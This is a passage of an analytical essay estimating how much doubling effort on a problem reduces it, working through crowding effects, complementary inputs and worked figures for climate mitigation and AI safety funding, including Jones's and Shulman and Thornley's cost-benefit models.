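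Past spending also measures accumulated useful work imperfectly. If half of the earlier $1 billion went into approaches that no longer matter, the useful total by the deadline is $2.09 billion, and doubling this year's spending removes 0.67% of the risk instead of 0.55%.

### Effort that hasn't happened yet

Future effort matters because, if returns are logarithmic, the value of an extra dollar depends on the total people will have spent by the time they need the solution. That total can differ greatly between two fields with the same budget today. 80,000 Hours has no general method for dealing with future effort, but it suggests avoiding extremely low neglectedness scores and considering how resources are likely to change as well as their current size.

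Cotton-Barratt (2015) applies the idea to AI safety in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compares work for a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Few people in 2015 thought the early scenario was more likely. But if AI arrives later, more people will have had more time to work on safety, so an extra unit of work now adds proportionally less.

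He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median guesses were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early one, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable. The guesses are old and come from a small group (five people, for two of the three figures), and beliefs about AI timing have changed a lot since. They still show how an expected tenfold difference in future effort can outweigh a large difference in likelihood.

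That calculation assumes that extra work today doesn't change how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger until the deadline. The value of extra work then depends on how much has been done so far instead of on the final total. The median guess was that the later scenario had received three times as much work so far. Since 0.22 × 3 is 0.66, work on the early scenario becomes about two-thirds as valuable as work on the later one, which reverses the ranking.

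### Crowding in and crowding out

Extra effort can attract more effort from others (crowding in) or lead them to cut back (crowding out). In the ten-year example, doubling this year's spending with an extra $100 million removes 0.55% of the risk if nobody reacts. If the field stays proportionally larger from then on, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, the same $100 million removes about 1.3%. If other funders withdraw 50 cents for every extra dollar, the $100 million removes 0.28%.

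Crowding in attracts money and labour that could have done good elsewhere. When other funders withdraw money instead, they can spend it on something else, so a donor whose gift is fully crowded out has in effect paid for whatever those funders choose next. An estimate of f that includes other funders' and workers' reactions should therefore also count the gains and losses in other fields, and I suspect few do.

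In his earlier work on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that extra work on a problem doesn't change how much others fund it. He thinks this is roughly right in the very short term, but that extra work may attract resources over the medium term and may displace them over the long term, as funders notice that the best opportunities have gone. He had no data to test this. When funders react matters as well as how much, because money that arrives early has longer to produce a result.

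He does account for money that a solution frees up. If a donor's extra dollar helps finish a malaria vaccine sooner, other people need to spend one dollar less at the end. He suggests valuing the freed dollar at, say, 80 cents if they would use it a little less well than the donor. He expects this adjustment to change the answer by no more than a factor of two in most cases worth funding.

Some work is useful mainly because it crowds in other work. Toby Ord, then Cotton-Barratt's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, thinks that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growing too fast might damage the movement. An hour of specific research on a risk that is decades away might be worth less than a tenth of an hour of the same research done later, because the researcher could easily be studying the wrong problem. "Doubling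 the effort" could therefore mean very different things, depending on whether the new people recruit or do research.

### Inputs that can't replace one another

So far effort has been a single quantity, but fields need money, skilled people, equipment and time. When a problem receives several kinds of input, 80,000 Hours scores it on whichever makes the field look most crowded. If $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff go into a problem, the money decides the neglectedness score. That is sensible if money can buy whatever the field lacks, but otherwise a well-funded field may score as crowded even though it is very short of people.

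The formula for direct effort also assumed that one kind of effort can replace another. If effective effort is instead the square root of the product of direct and indirect effort, each makes the other more useful. Doubling direct effort alone then multiplies effective effort by 1.41 and achieves half of what doubling both would, or 5% instead of 10%. If direct effort is 1% of spending, the earlier formula gives 0.14%, about 35 times less. In ageing research, a few specialists who know how to apply general biomedical findings might matter far out of proportion to their share of the budget.

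In the most rigid case, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. If a field has twice as much computing power as its researchers can use, doubling the number of researchers doubles the output, and doubling the computing power adds nothing.

Time is often the hardest input to replace. Ord compares some research to building a skyscraper, where workers have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Suppose a safety project would take ten years, including five years of steps that must be done in sequence. Doubling the staff shortens the project to seven and a half years at best, and no number of staff can shorten it below five. Doubling the staff could therefore let the project meet a deadline eight years away, but not one four years away. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others he discusses, and notes that the examples he knows from business involve delays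 of a couple of years at most.

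## What doubling climate mitigation would achieve

Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions or removing the gases from the air. Doubling it could mean doubling investment in clean energy and other low-carbon projects, or doubling charitable giving for the same purpose. The investment is more than 100 times as large as the giving.

### Investment and philanthropy

The $1.265 trillion a year that 80,000 Hours cites came from the Climate Policy Initiative (CPI), a research organisation that adds up public and private climate spending. CPI's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for 2024 at $2.0 trillion, of which $1.9 trillion went to mitigation. Its early estimate for 2025 is about $2.06 trillion. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which covers only energy, expects a similar amount, $2.2 trillion, to go to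 renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification in 2026, and $1.2 trillion to oil, gas and coal (*Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, 2026).

Most of this is indirect effort. Households spent $333 billion in 2024, including $111 billion on electric cars. The IEA's *World Energy Investment* (2025) says that cutting emissions is often not the main reason for investing in clean technologies that already compete on cost. For a similar reason, 80,000 Hours' 2016 profile lowered its annual estimate from $100 billion–$1 trillion to an "effective" $10 billion–$100 billion.

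Philanthropy is closer to direct effort. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to mitigation in 2024, according to *Funding trends 2026* (ClimateWorks, 2026). *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) reports $6 billion for the same year, which seems to count only foundations. If the total is $15 billion, philanthropy is about 0.8% of mitigation investment.

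Suppose doubling all mitigation investment would cut future emissions by 10%, and returns are logarithmic. The effect of doubling philanthropy then depends on how much investment each donated dollar brings about.

| What doubles | Extra money from those doubling it | Future emissions removed |
|---|---|---|
| All mitigation investment | $1.9 trillion | 10% |
| Philanthropy, if $1 does the work of $1 of investment | $15 billion | 0.11% |
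| Philanthropy, if $1 does the work of $10 | $15 billion | 1.1% |
| Philanthropy, if $1 does the work of $100 | $15 billion | 8.4% |

Even two people who both mean philanthropy could differ almost 80-fold because they disagree about leverage.

Evidence on leverage is thin. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025) says that philanthropy can take risks and catalyse public and private investment, but this is an aim rather than a measured result. Abraham and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 70 deals in developing countries, in which total project spending was about $30 for each dollar of risk-absorbing equity. Some of that $30 would probably have been spent anyway, and buying equity is a different activity from lobbying for a law. Policy advocacy could do far better than 30 to 1 because, as 80,000 Hours points out, shifting even a small share of such a large budget moves a lot of money.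 It could also achieve nothing if the law was going to pass anyway.

### The case for 10%

The forum post that proposed raising climate change's solvability score from 4 to 6 used the larger baseline. It assumed that investment would stay at CPI's 2015–16 figure of $463 billion a year, which comes to $13.9 trillion over the 30 years from 2020 to 2050.

The post compared investment with the cost of 80 solutions catalogued by Project Drawdown, a research group. Together, the solutions would avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050 at a cost of $29.6 trillion. If emissions stayed at 37 billion tonnes a year, they would total 1,110 billion tonnes over the same period. Doubling investment would raise it to $27.8 trillion, roughly the cost of all 80 solutions, so the post concluded that a doubling would solve between 10% and 100% of the problem. It used the 10% figure to be conservative.

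Taken literally, the numbers imply more than 10%. The extra $13.9 trillion is 47% of Drawdown's total cost, so at the average cost of about $29 a tonne it would avoid 44% of the emissions. But the average is the wrong cost to use if some solutions are much cheaper than others. Suppose the cost per tonne rises steadily from zero to $57, which gives the same average. The extra money would then avoid 64% of the emissions if nobody has yet paid for the cheap solutions, but only 26% if the existing $13.9 trillion has already paid for them.

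The post doesn't say what the existing investment buys. It assumes emissions stay flat with that investment in place, so the money must either fund something not on Drawdown's list or offset emissions growth elsewhere. If it offsets growth, some of the extra money might have to do the same.

Climate spending has since risen well beyond the doubling that the post imagined. CPI's totals for 2020 to 2025 add up to about $9.9 trillion, while twice $463 billion a year would have been $5.6 trillion over the same six years. The world has therefore already spent a third of Drawdown's 30-year cost. Yet global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a measure that includes other greenhouse gases. That was only 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, and the estimate is too uncertain to tell whether emissions have begun to fall, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns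 world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

The record makes it hard to believe that $29.6 trillion would be enough to remove nearly all emissions by 2050, but it doesn't disprove it. A solar farm built in 2025 will avoid emissions for decades, and emissions might have risen a lot without the investment. CPI has also changed its methods and data over the years.

More recent estimates of the cost are much higher than Drawdown's, which works out at about $1 trillion a year. Abraham and colleagues compile scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century, which require an average of $7.8 trillion a year between 2025 and 2030. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because CPI counts the total cost of a low-carbon investment and other analysts may count only the extra cost over a conventional one. If $7.8 trillion is right, doubling today's $1.9 trillion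 would close about a third of the funding shortfall. The share of the needed emissions cuts it would achieve could be larger or smaller.

80,000 Hours doesn't use the 10% figure or any other percentage in its 2024 reassessment. To support its view that climate change is relatively tractable, it cites past successes such as the fast construction of nuclear power stations in the 1970s and 1980s and the one-third fall in British emissions per person since 2007.

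### What another tonne costs

A more careful bottom-up estimate would use an abatement cost curve. Analysts list measures that could cut emissions, such as replacing a coal plant with wind turbines or insulating a house, and estimate how many tonnes each would avoid and the cost per tonne. They draw each measure as a bar, with the cheapest per tonne on the left. The bar's width is the amount avoided, its height is the cost per tonne, and its area is the total cost. Some bars lie below zero because those measures save more money than they cost.

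The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated in its Sixth Assessment Report (2022) that measures costing up to $100 per tonne of emissions avoided could cut global emissions in 2030 by at least half of their 2019 level, which was about 59 billion tonnes. More than half of that cut could come from measures costing less than $20 a tonne.

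As an illustration based on these estimates, suppose measures could avoid 30 billion tonnes a year, half at $0 to $20 a tonne and half at $20 to $100, with the cost per tonne rising evenly within each half. The first 15 billion tonnes would cost $150 billion a year and the second 15 billion would cost $900 billion, six times as much. Doubling annual spending from $150 billion to $300 billion would avoid another 4.6 billion tonnes, and doubling it again would avoid another 5.1 billion, so returns are close to logarithmic over this range. After the first $150 billion, 44 billion tonnes a year remain, so the first doubling has an f of about 10%.

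That 10% supports only limited conclusions. We can't place the world's $1.9 trillion on the curve, because a cost per tonne normally subtracts lifetime fuel savings, while an investment total counts upfront spending. The bars also affect each other. For instance, an efficient heat pump avoids less carbon if its electricity is already clean. And people may not adopt a measure even if its bar is low. A landlord who pays for insulation while the tenant pays for heating has little reason to insulate, even when insulation saves money overall.

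Donors may be able to cut emissions at a lower cost per tonne than any option on the curve. Halving one's own emissions saves between 2 and 10 tonnes a year, and 80,000 Hours says that a well-chosen $10 donation could do more. That implies a cost of no more than $1 to $5 a tonne. Compared with Drawdown's average of $29, a donated dollar would cut at least 6 to 29 times as many tonnes. The f for doubling philanthropy in the earlier table would then be roughly 0.6% to 3%. However, the $10 claim is a rough judgement about what one fund could achieve, and the next $15 billion would surely cut fewer tonnes per dollar than the next $10.

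### Falling prices and slow permits

An abatement cost curve shows costs at one point in time, and some of those costs have fallen sharply. Between 2010 and 2024, the lifetime cost of electricity fell by about 90% for solar panels and 70% for onshore wind, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%, according to Abraham and colleagues. Past purchases caused part of this fall through the experience curve, so an investment can be worth much more than the emissions it avoids directly.

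German solar subsidies are the standard example. In the 2000s, Germany became the world's largest solar market by generously subsidizing a technology that was then an expensive way to avoid carbon emissions. 80,000 Hours credits the policy with helping to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. Dividing the cost of the subsidies by the tonnes of carbon that German panels avoided would have made the policy look like poor value, but that calculation omits the benefit of lower prices to everyone who bought panels later.

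Falling prices also make dollars a worse measure of effort. If the price of solar panels halves and people install the same number, spending halves but the effect on emissions doesn't change. Growth in climate finance slowed from 16% in 2023 to 6% in 2024 and an estimated 2.5% in 2025, and CPI thinks cheaper technology may explain some of the slowdown.

But clean equipment is useful only if the grid can support it. In 2025 the world spent about $1 trillion on power generation and $400 billion on grids. The IEA wants grid spending to approach generation spending, and says it is held back by slow permits, shortages of transformers and cables, and the weak finances of many utilities. Grid materials have nearly doubled in price in five years. Grid spending should reach almost $550 billion in 2026, which will help, but a solar farm still achieves little while it waits for a connection.

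Politics limits the returns as well. A country that pays to cut its emissions gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each country tends to do too little. Economists have recommended carbon prices for decades, yet 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that the average global price is minus $10.49 a tonne once fossil fuel subsidies are included. Policy can also change quickly, and in China uncertainty over new pricing rules for renewable power contributed to a sharp fall in investment in 2025.

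The f for a doubling therefore depends on where the money goes. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of mitigation finance, while industry received $29 billion in 2024. Cars emit about four times as much as cement production, but electric cars get far more than four times the attention. Doubling every budget in proportion would send most of the new money to markets that private investors already fund. Putting the same sum into cement, grids and early-stage technologies might achieve considerably more, though those fields couldn't absorb anywhere near $1.9 trillion at once.

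### A decade of rising investment

Climate investment has already doubled twice since 2015–16, from $463 billion to $2.0 trillion a year. Projections of warming have improved over roughly the same period, but comparing the two could be misleading. The projections come mainly from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report.

| Date of projection | Warming by 2100 on current policies | Reported by |
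|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3.9°C | 80,000 Hours |
| About 2015 | about 4°C | Dawn |
| 2024 | 2.7°C | 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | 3.1°C | *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | *Emissions Gap Report 2025* |
| October 2026 | 2.8°C | Mail & Guardian |

The same history gives different estimates of what a doubling achieves, depending on the measure. If projected warming fell from 4°C to 2.8°C while investment rose 4.3-fold, each doubling was accompanied by a 16% fall. But about 1.4°C of that warming has already happened, and cutting emissions cannot prevent it. Excluding that 1.4°C, the fall is from 2.6°C to 1.4°C, or 25% per doubling. Annual emissions remain at record levels, so by that measure two doublings have achieved no visible reduction.

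None of them is a good estimate of f, because too much else changed. Changes in method explain 0.1°C of the 0.3°C improvement between the 2024 and 2025 reports, and the two projections from 2024 in the table differ by 0.4°C, a third of the decade's improvement. The starting projection of 4°C may also have been too high, which would make the later progress look larger. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, while solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts.

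Investment made solar panels cheaper, and the lower prices attracted more investment. About 70% of the increase in clean energy spending over the five years to 2025 came from countries that import more fossil fuel than they export, and much of it was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine or an attempt to lead new industries. Investment in fossil fuels has continued alongside clean investment, and the IEA expects coal investment to reach $180 billion in 2026, the most since 2012.

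Warming projections can change for reasons unrelated to spending. In the 2026 report, countries' pledges imply 2.6°C of warming, up from 2.3–2.5°C a year earlier, while investment was at a record high over the same period. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the report, attributes the change to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

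UNEP reports evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, so mitigation probably has some effect. Crediting investment with the full 25% per doubling would probably overstate its effect, since some of the improvement would have happened anyway. But the figure also misses some of the effect, because much of the equipment bought since 2020 has barely begun to avoid emissions. The record is consistent with an f of 5% or 20% for all climate investment, and we can't tell from it which is closer.

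### From tonnes to extreme warming

So far, "the problem" has meant emissions or average warming. 80,000 Hours' original score was for the tail risk, which can fall much faster than emissions.

The IPCC estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (1,000 GtCO2) is "likely" to cause between 0.27°C and 0.63°C of warming, meaning a probability of at least 66%. To estimate the chance of warming outside this range, we have to assume a shape for the whole distribution. We use a lognormal because it can't go below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. If the range covers one standard deviation either side of the middle on a log scale, the median is 0.41°C and the standard deviation σ, in natural log units, is 0.42. The mean is then 0.45°C, the same as the IPCC's best estimate.

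If future emissions total C thousand GtCO2, then

chance of more than T degrees of further warming = 1 − Φ(ln(T ÷ 0.41C) ÷ 0.42)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The world emits about 200 GtCO2 every five years, so at the current rate it would emit another 3,000 GtCO2 by about 2100. Those emissions would carry a 4.8% chance of more than 2.5°C of further warming, which on top of today's 1.4°C would bring the total to nearly 4°C. Cutting them by 20%, to 2,400 GtCO2, would lower that chance to 1.4%. The cut would therefore remove about 70% of this tail risk, although it would lower average future warming by only 20%.

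This happens because extreme warming requires both high emissions and a very sensitive climate. With emissions of 3,000 GtCO2, the climate has to warm by at least 0.83°C per 1,000 GtCO2 to cross the threshold. That minimum rises to 1.04°C with emissions of 2,400 GtCO2, and very little of the distribution of climate sensitivity lies above it.

The answer depends on the assumed shape, however, and the IPCC's likely range says little about it.

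| Assumed distribution | Chance with 3,000 GtCO2 | With 2,400 GtCO2 | Share of the tail removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.45°C, standard deviation 0.18°C | 1.7% | 0.05% | 97% |
| Lognormal, range covers 68% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 70% |
| Lognormal, range covers 66% | 5.7% | 1.8% | 67% |
| Power law above 0.63°C, with exponent 3 | 6.9% | 3.5% | 49% |

A fatter tail makes the risk larger and reduces the share of it that a 20% cut removes. That share also depends on the threshold. Under the first lognormal, the cut removes half the chance of a further 1.5°C of warming and about 80% of the chance of a further 3.5°C.

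The lognormal gives a 13% chance of at least 2.0°C of further warming, or 3.4°C in all. Interia's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news report on UNEP's latest projections, gives a 10% chance of exceeding 3.4°C. Their rough agreement is weak evidence for the lognormal at best, because UNEP's projections include methane and other gases, which the calculation here leaves out.

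We can now convert an f for emissions into an f for the tail. Under the lognormal distribution, a 1% cut in future emissions removes about 5% of the chance of a further 2.5°C, and a 10% cut removes 42%. If doubling all climate investment avoids 10% of emissions, the solvability score for extreme warming should be above 7, higher than the forum post's proposed 6. An f of 1% for the tail would mean that doubling avoids only 0.2% of future emissions. That looks far too low for $1.9 trillion a year, but it is within the range for doubling philanthropy. The estimate for philanthropy in the earlier table was 0.11%, assuming a donated dollar achieves no more than any other dollar.

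The calculation treats future emissions as known, but they are uncertain. If there is a 90% chance that the world emits 2,400 GtCO2 and a 10% chance that climate policy collapses and it emits 5,000, the chance of a further 2.5°C of warming is 4.5%. The collapse accounts for over two-thirds of this risk. Work that cuts emissions by 20% only in the more likely case reduces the risk by 22%, while work that cuts them by 20% in both cases, as cheaper clean technology might, reduces it by 57%. A law that a hostile government would repeal would cut emissions only in the more likely case, so it may reduce tail risk less than its expected emissions cuts suggest.

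### Why extreme warming isn't the same as existential risk

Humanity would very probably survive 4°C of warming, so removing 70% of the chance of nearly 4°C doesn't remove 70% of the existential risk from climate change. 80,000 Hours puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction at less than 1 in 1,000,000. It considers even 13°C of warming, which would happen only if people burned almost all recoverable fossil fuel and a disputed cloud feedback proved real. One expert guessed that hundreds of millions of people would die at 13°C. That would be an unprecedented disaster, but large areas would remain habitable and people could still grow food in many of them.

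Most of the existential risk from climate change is indirect. Warming could drive migration, scarcity and political instability, which could contribute to a war between great powers or make it harder for countries to cooperate on other dangers. 80,000 Hours guesses that these effects add something like 1 in 10,000 to existential risk. It calls the reasoning speculative, and the number is not based on a model.

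How much of that 1 in 10,000 risk mitigation would remove depends on how the danger grows with temperature. If the danger comes entirely from warming above the 2.5°C threshold, a 20% cut in emissions lowers existential risk by about 7 in 100,000. If it grows in proportion to future warming, so that moderate warming also matters, the same cut lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000. 80,000 Hours also thinks working directly on a threat such as great power war is usually better than trying to reduce it through climate work, especially when so many people already work on climate change.

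Some people dispute estimates this low. 80,000 Hours refers readers to Kemp and colleagues' *Climate Endgame*, which argues that researchers still underrate the worst cases. Climate models may also contain undetected errors, and outcomes worse than predicted would do more harm than better ones would do good. 80,000 Hours replies that the same argument applies to other catastrophic risks, which scientists understand less well than the climate. That is a fair point about which risks to prioritize, but it gives no reason to be confident that the climate risk is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

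Another f is appropriate if the main concern is how many people climate change kills. R. Daniel Bressler projected 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stays at 2.4°C. Reducing warming by about two-fifths would therefore prevent almost nine-tenths of the deaths. He counted only deaths from heat, not those from floods, crop failures or conflict.

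## What doubling AI safety effort would achieve

AI safety has no unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide, which climate analysts can count and use to estimate warming. People can count papers, staff or corrected faults, but nobody knows how many of these it takes to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Every published figure for f therefore rests on judgement, and the judgements differ partly because people have different ideas of which field is being doubled.

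### How large the field is

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 count of 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI. About 600 of them do technical research and 500 work on governance, policy and advocacy. The count covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand. A similar count for 2022 was 400, though some of the growth probably comes from a more thorough search.

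The count is too low for some organisations and too high for others. A researcher at one university centre said it had 18 technical staff, but the list has 10. A researcher at another centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff should be on the list. AI companies are the biggest uncertainty. The list has 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that four companies had about 373 safety-oriented staff, or 3.4% of their employees, including some 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Her definition may be broader than the list's, since she also worries about ordinary errors and harm to users' mental health.

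Publications don't conclusively show how much of AI companies' research is on safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compares companies' published output, but notes that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does, and that a front-page post is different from an entry in a paper index.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers 13 philanthropic funders, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

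| What is counted | Size |
|---|---|
| Staff of organisations that call their work AI safety, 2025 | 1,100 |
| People focused on the main risks from advanced AI, as 80,000 Hours estimates | a few thousand |
| Safety staff at four AI companies, 2026 | about 373 |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments, 2025 | $351 million |
| Thirteen philanthropic funders, 2025 | about $566 million |
| The same funders, expected for 2026 | about $1.85 billion |

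The 2026 total is rough. It counts some money twice because some of these funders give to one another. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and $200 million that Longview Philanthropy listed as a target on a page it has since taken down. Some of the commitments also pay for work after 2026. For example, Redwood Research, a technical lab, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

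Public money is harder to total. Governments employ at least 135 of the 1,100 people, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The UK institute also runs a research fund of over £27 million, but companies and philanthropists pay for part of it.

The choice of baseline matters even if everyone agrees on the returns. Suppose f is 1% and returns are logarithmic. If the field has 1,100 people, adding another 1,100 removes 1% of the risk. If it has 3,000, adding 1,100 removes only 0.45%. A field can also triple its spending without tripling its number of researchers, because Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power.

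### One percentage point a year

80,000 Hours gave no calculation for its old figure of 1%, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) shows some of its working. It starts with the chance that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built it immediately. It puts that chance at 50% for 2022, which is a guess between two others. The risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any safety work, and Toby Ord had put the risk for the whole century at 10%, allowing for a good deal of future safety work.

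The paper then estimates that each year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. It speeds up as more researchers join and as AI systems come to resemble the one that matters, which makes experiments more relevant. The paper guesses that these effects roughly cancel, so that research reduces the risk at a steady rate. It describes the estimates as very uncertain, but its argument only requires them to be right to within a factor of ten.

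The paper doesn't give an f, but the straight line implies one if doubling the effort also doubles the pace.

| Years until superintelligence | Risk on current plans | Risk with doubled effort throughout | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 67% |

If the doubling lasts only one year of the ten, the risk falls from 40% to 39%, and f is 2.5%. The same judgement about annual progress can therefore produce values of f from 2.5% to 67%. The assumed pace of research also matters. If twice as many researchers make progress only 23% faster, as in the AI software model discussed earlier, the ten-year f drops from 25% to about 6%.

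If safety is an all-or-nothing problem, like the theorem discussed earlier, the same 50 years of required work can also give an f of zero, because doubling effort over the ten years left completes only 20 years' worth. The paper's straight line assumes that each year of progress is useful even if the work is never finished. That is true of some research, such as finding a better way to detect a dangerous system, but it might not be true of proving that a training method is safe.

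### Jones's model

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing AI risk. His answer depends largely on the numbers he puts into the formula from the earlier discussion of response curves.

He sets the risk without any spending at 1%, as a one-time danger about ten years away, and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it. To calibrate the effectiveness of spending, he asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. Call that fraction ξ (xi). His baseline is 50%. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year for T years, then

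remaining risk = 1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

If ξ is 50% and T is ten years, spending 10% of GDP annually adds up to one year's GDP. This halves the removable half of the risk, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.75%.

Jones didn't use data to set ξ. He chose 50% as a baseline and let it range from 0 to 99% in his simulations. That is a reasonable way to explore a quantity nobody has measured, but his recommended budgets follow from an assumption about effectiveness, so they can't be evidence for it.

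The $1.85 billion expected from philanthropists in 2026 is 0.0064% of US GDP, which is about $29 trillion. The formula can be used to calculate f for different budgets.

| Annual spending, share of US GDP | Risk left after ten years | f for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0064% ($1.85 billion) | 0.9998% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% ($29 billion) | 0.997% | 0.3% |
| 1% ($290 billion) | 0.967% | 3.2% |
| 5% ($1.45 trillion) | 0.854% | 12% |
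| 15.8% ($4.6 trillion) | 0.667% | 17% |

At today's spending, f is about one-fiftieth of 80,000 Hours' figure of 1%. This low value is weak evidence about AI safety, because the curve is almost straight at small budgets. For a field that spends less than a ten-thousandth of GDP, the curve doesn't account for early discoveries being easier, so the first $1 billion achieves scarcely more than the fiftieth billion. If returns were logarithmic, f would stay near 1% whether the field spent $10 million or $1 billion.

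Jones also does a quick calculation in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01%. This elasticity of 0.01 corresponds to an f of 0.7%. He calls it plausible but doesn't derive it. In his full model, the elasticity reaches 0.01 only once the country spends about 0.3% of GDP, or $85 billion a year, so using 0.01 for a field of today's size is much more optimistic than his model.

### Why the recommended budget is so large

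The last row of the table is Jones's optimum, which is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade to remove a third of a 1% risk. Spending this much can be worthwhile because US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption. By Jones's baseline numbers, the first dollar spent on mitigation saves about $4 worth of expected life among people already alive.

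| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger is 5 years away | 16.9% |
| Danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as two present lives each, with one for every person alive | 29.5% |

A shorter deadline raises the best annual budget but leaves less time to spend it. With five years, the country spends 16.9% of GDP a year and still faces a risk of 0.78%. With 20 years, it spends 10.2% a year and reduces the risk to 0.62%.

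The optimal budget can also fall suddenly to zero. It is above 5% of GDP when ξ, the share of removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove, is 20%, but it is zero when ξ is below about 15%. Across ten million simulations with varied inputs, the average optimum is 8.1% of GDP, yet a third of the runs give zero. This is partly because the first dollar on the model's curve has only a modest effect, and if that dollar isn't worth spending, none is. If the curve were very steep at the start, some spending would almost always be worthwhile.

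*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) compares Jones's result with global spending of just over $100 million in 2024. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) That spending figure is too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. One per cent of US GDP is about 160 times what philanthropists expect to give in 2026, so by this comparison the gap is now a little over two orders of magnitude. Including spending by governments and companies would shrink it further.

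### Shulman and Thornley's estimate

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it cares only about people alive today. The paper defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Starting mainly from Ord's figures, it estimates a 1.85% chance that one of these three sources will cause such a catastrophe over the next decade.

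Shulman and Thornley list measures they expect to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and claim that these would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support this, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match the evidence about ours. The measures would need to prevent a catastrophe in only one in 1,000 of these worlds. They think this is a low bar and that 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they give no model or data for either number.

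A fall of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount rate of 7% a year, this would be worth $646 billion, well above the cost. With a fall of 0.5 points and more typical values, the benefits would exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

The 0.1 points cover all three risks, so it is hard to derive an f for AI safety from them. Most of the money would go to biosecurity. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, about 3% of the itemised total. If AI's share of the benefit matches its share of the spending, the $10 billion removes about 0.3% of the decade's AI risk. If AI's share of the benefit matches its share of the risk instead, the $10 billion removes about 5%. Over the decade, that spending is an extra $1 billion a year, or about one and a half doublings of 2025 philanthropy, so f would be 0.2% in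 the first case and 3.6% in the second. Neither split comes from the paper, whose argument depends only on the total.

A programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of a donation. A 0.1-point fall in risk saves an expected five million lives worldwide at about $80,000 each, and a 0.5-point fall lowers the cost to $16,000 each. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post points out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for around $5,000. The comparison changes if future generations count, or if the AI portion of the programme is much better than the average.

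### How the figures compare

| Estimate | Extra effort | Effect assumed | f implied for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' old profile | A doubling | About 1% of the risk | 1% |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | One more year of research | 1 point from a 50% risk | 2.5% to 67% |
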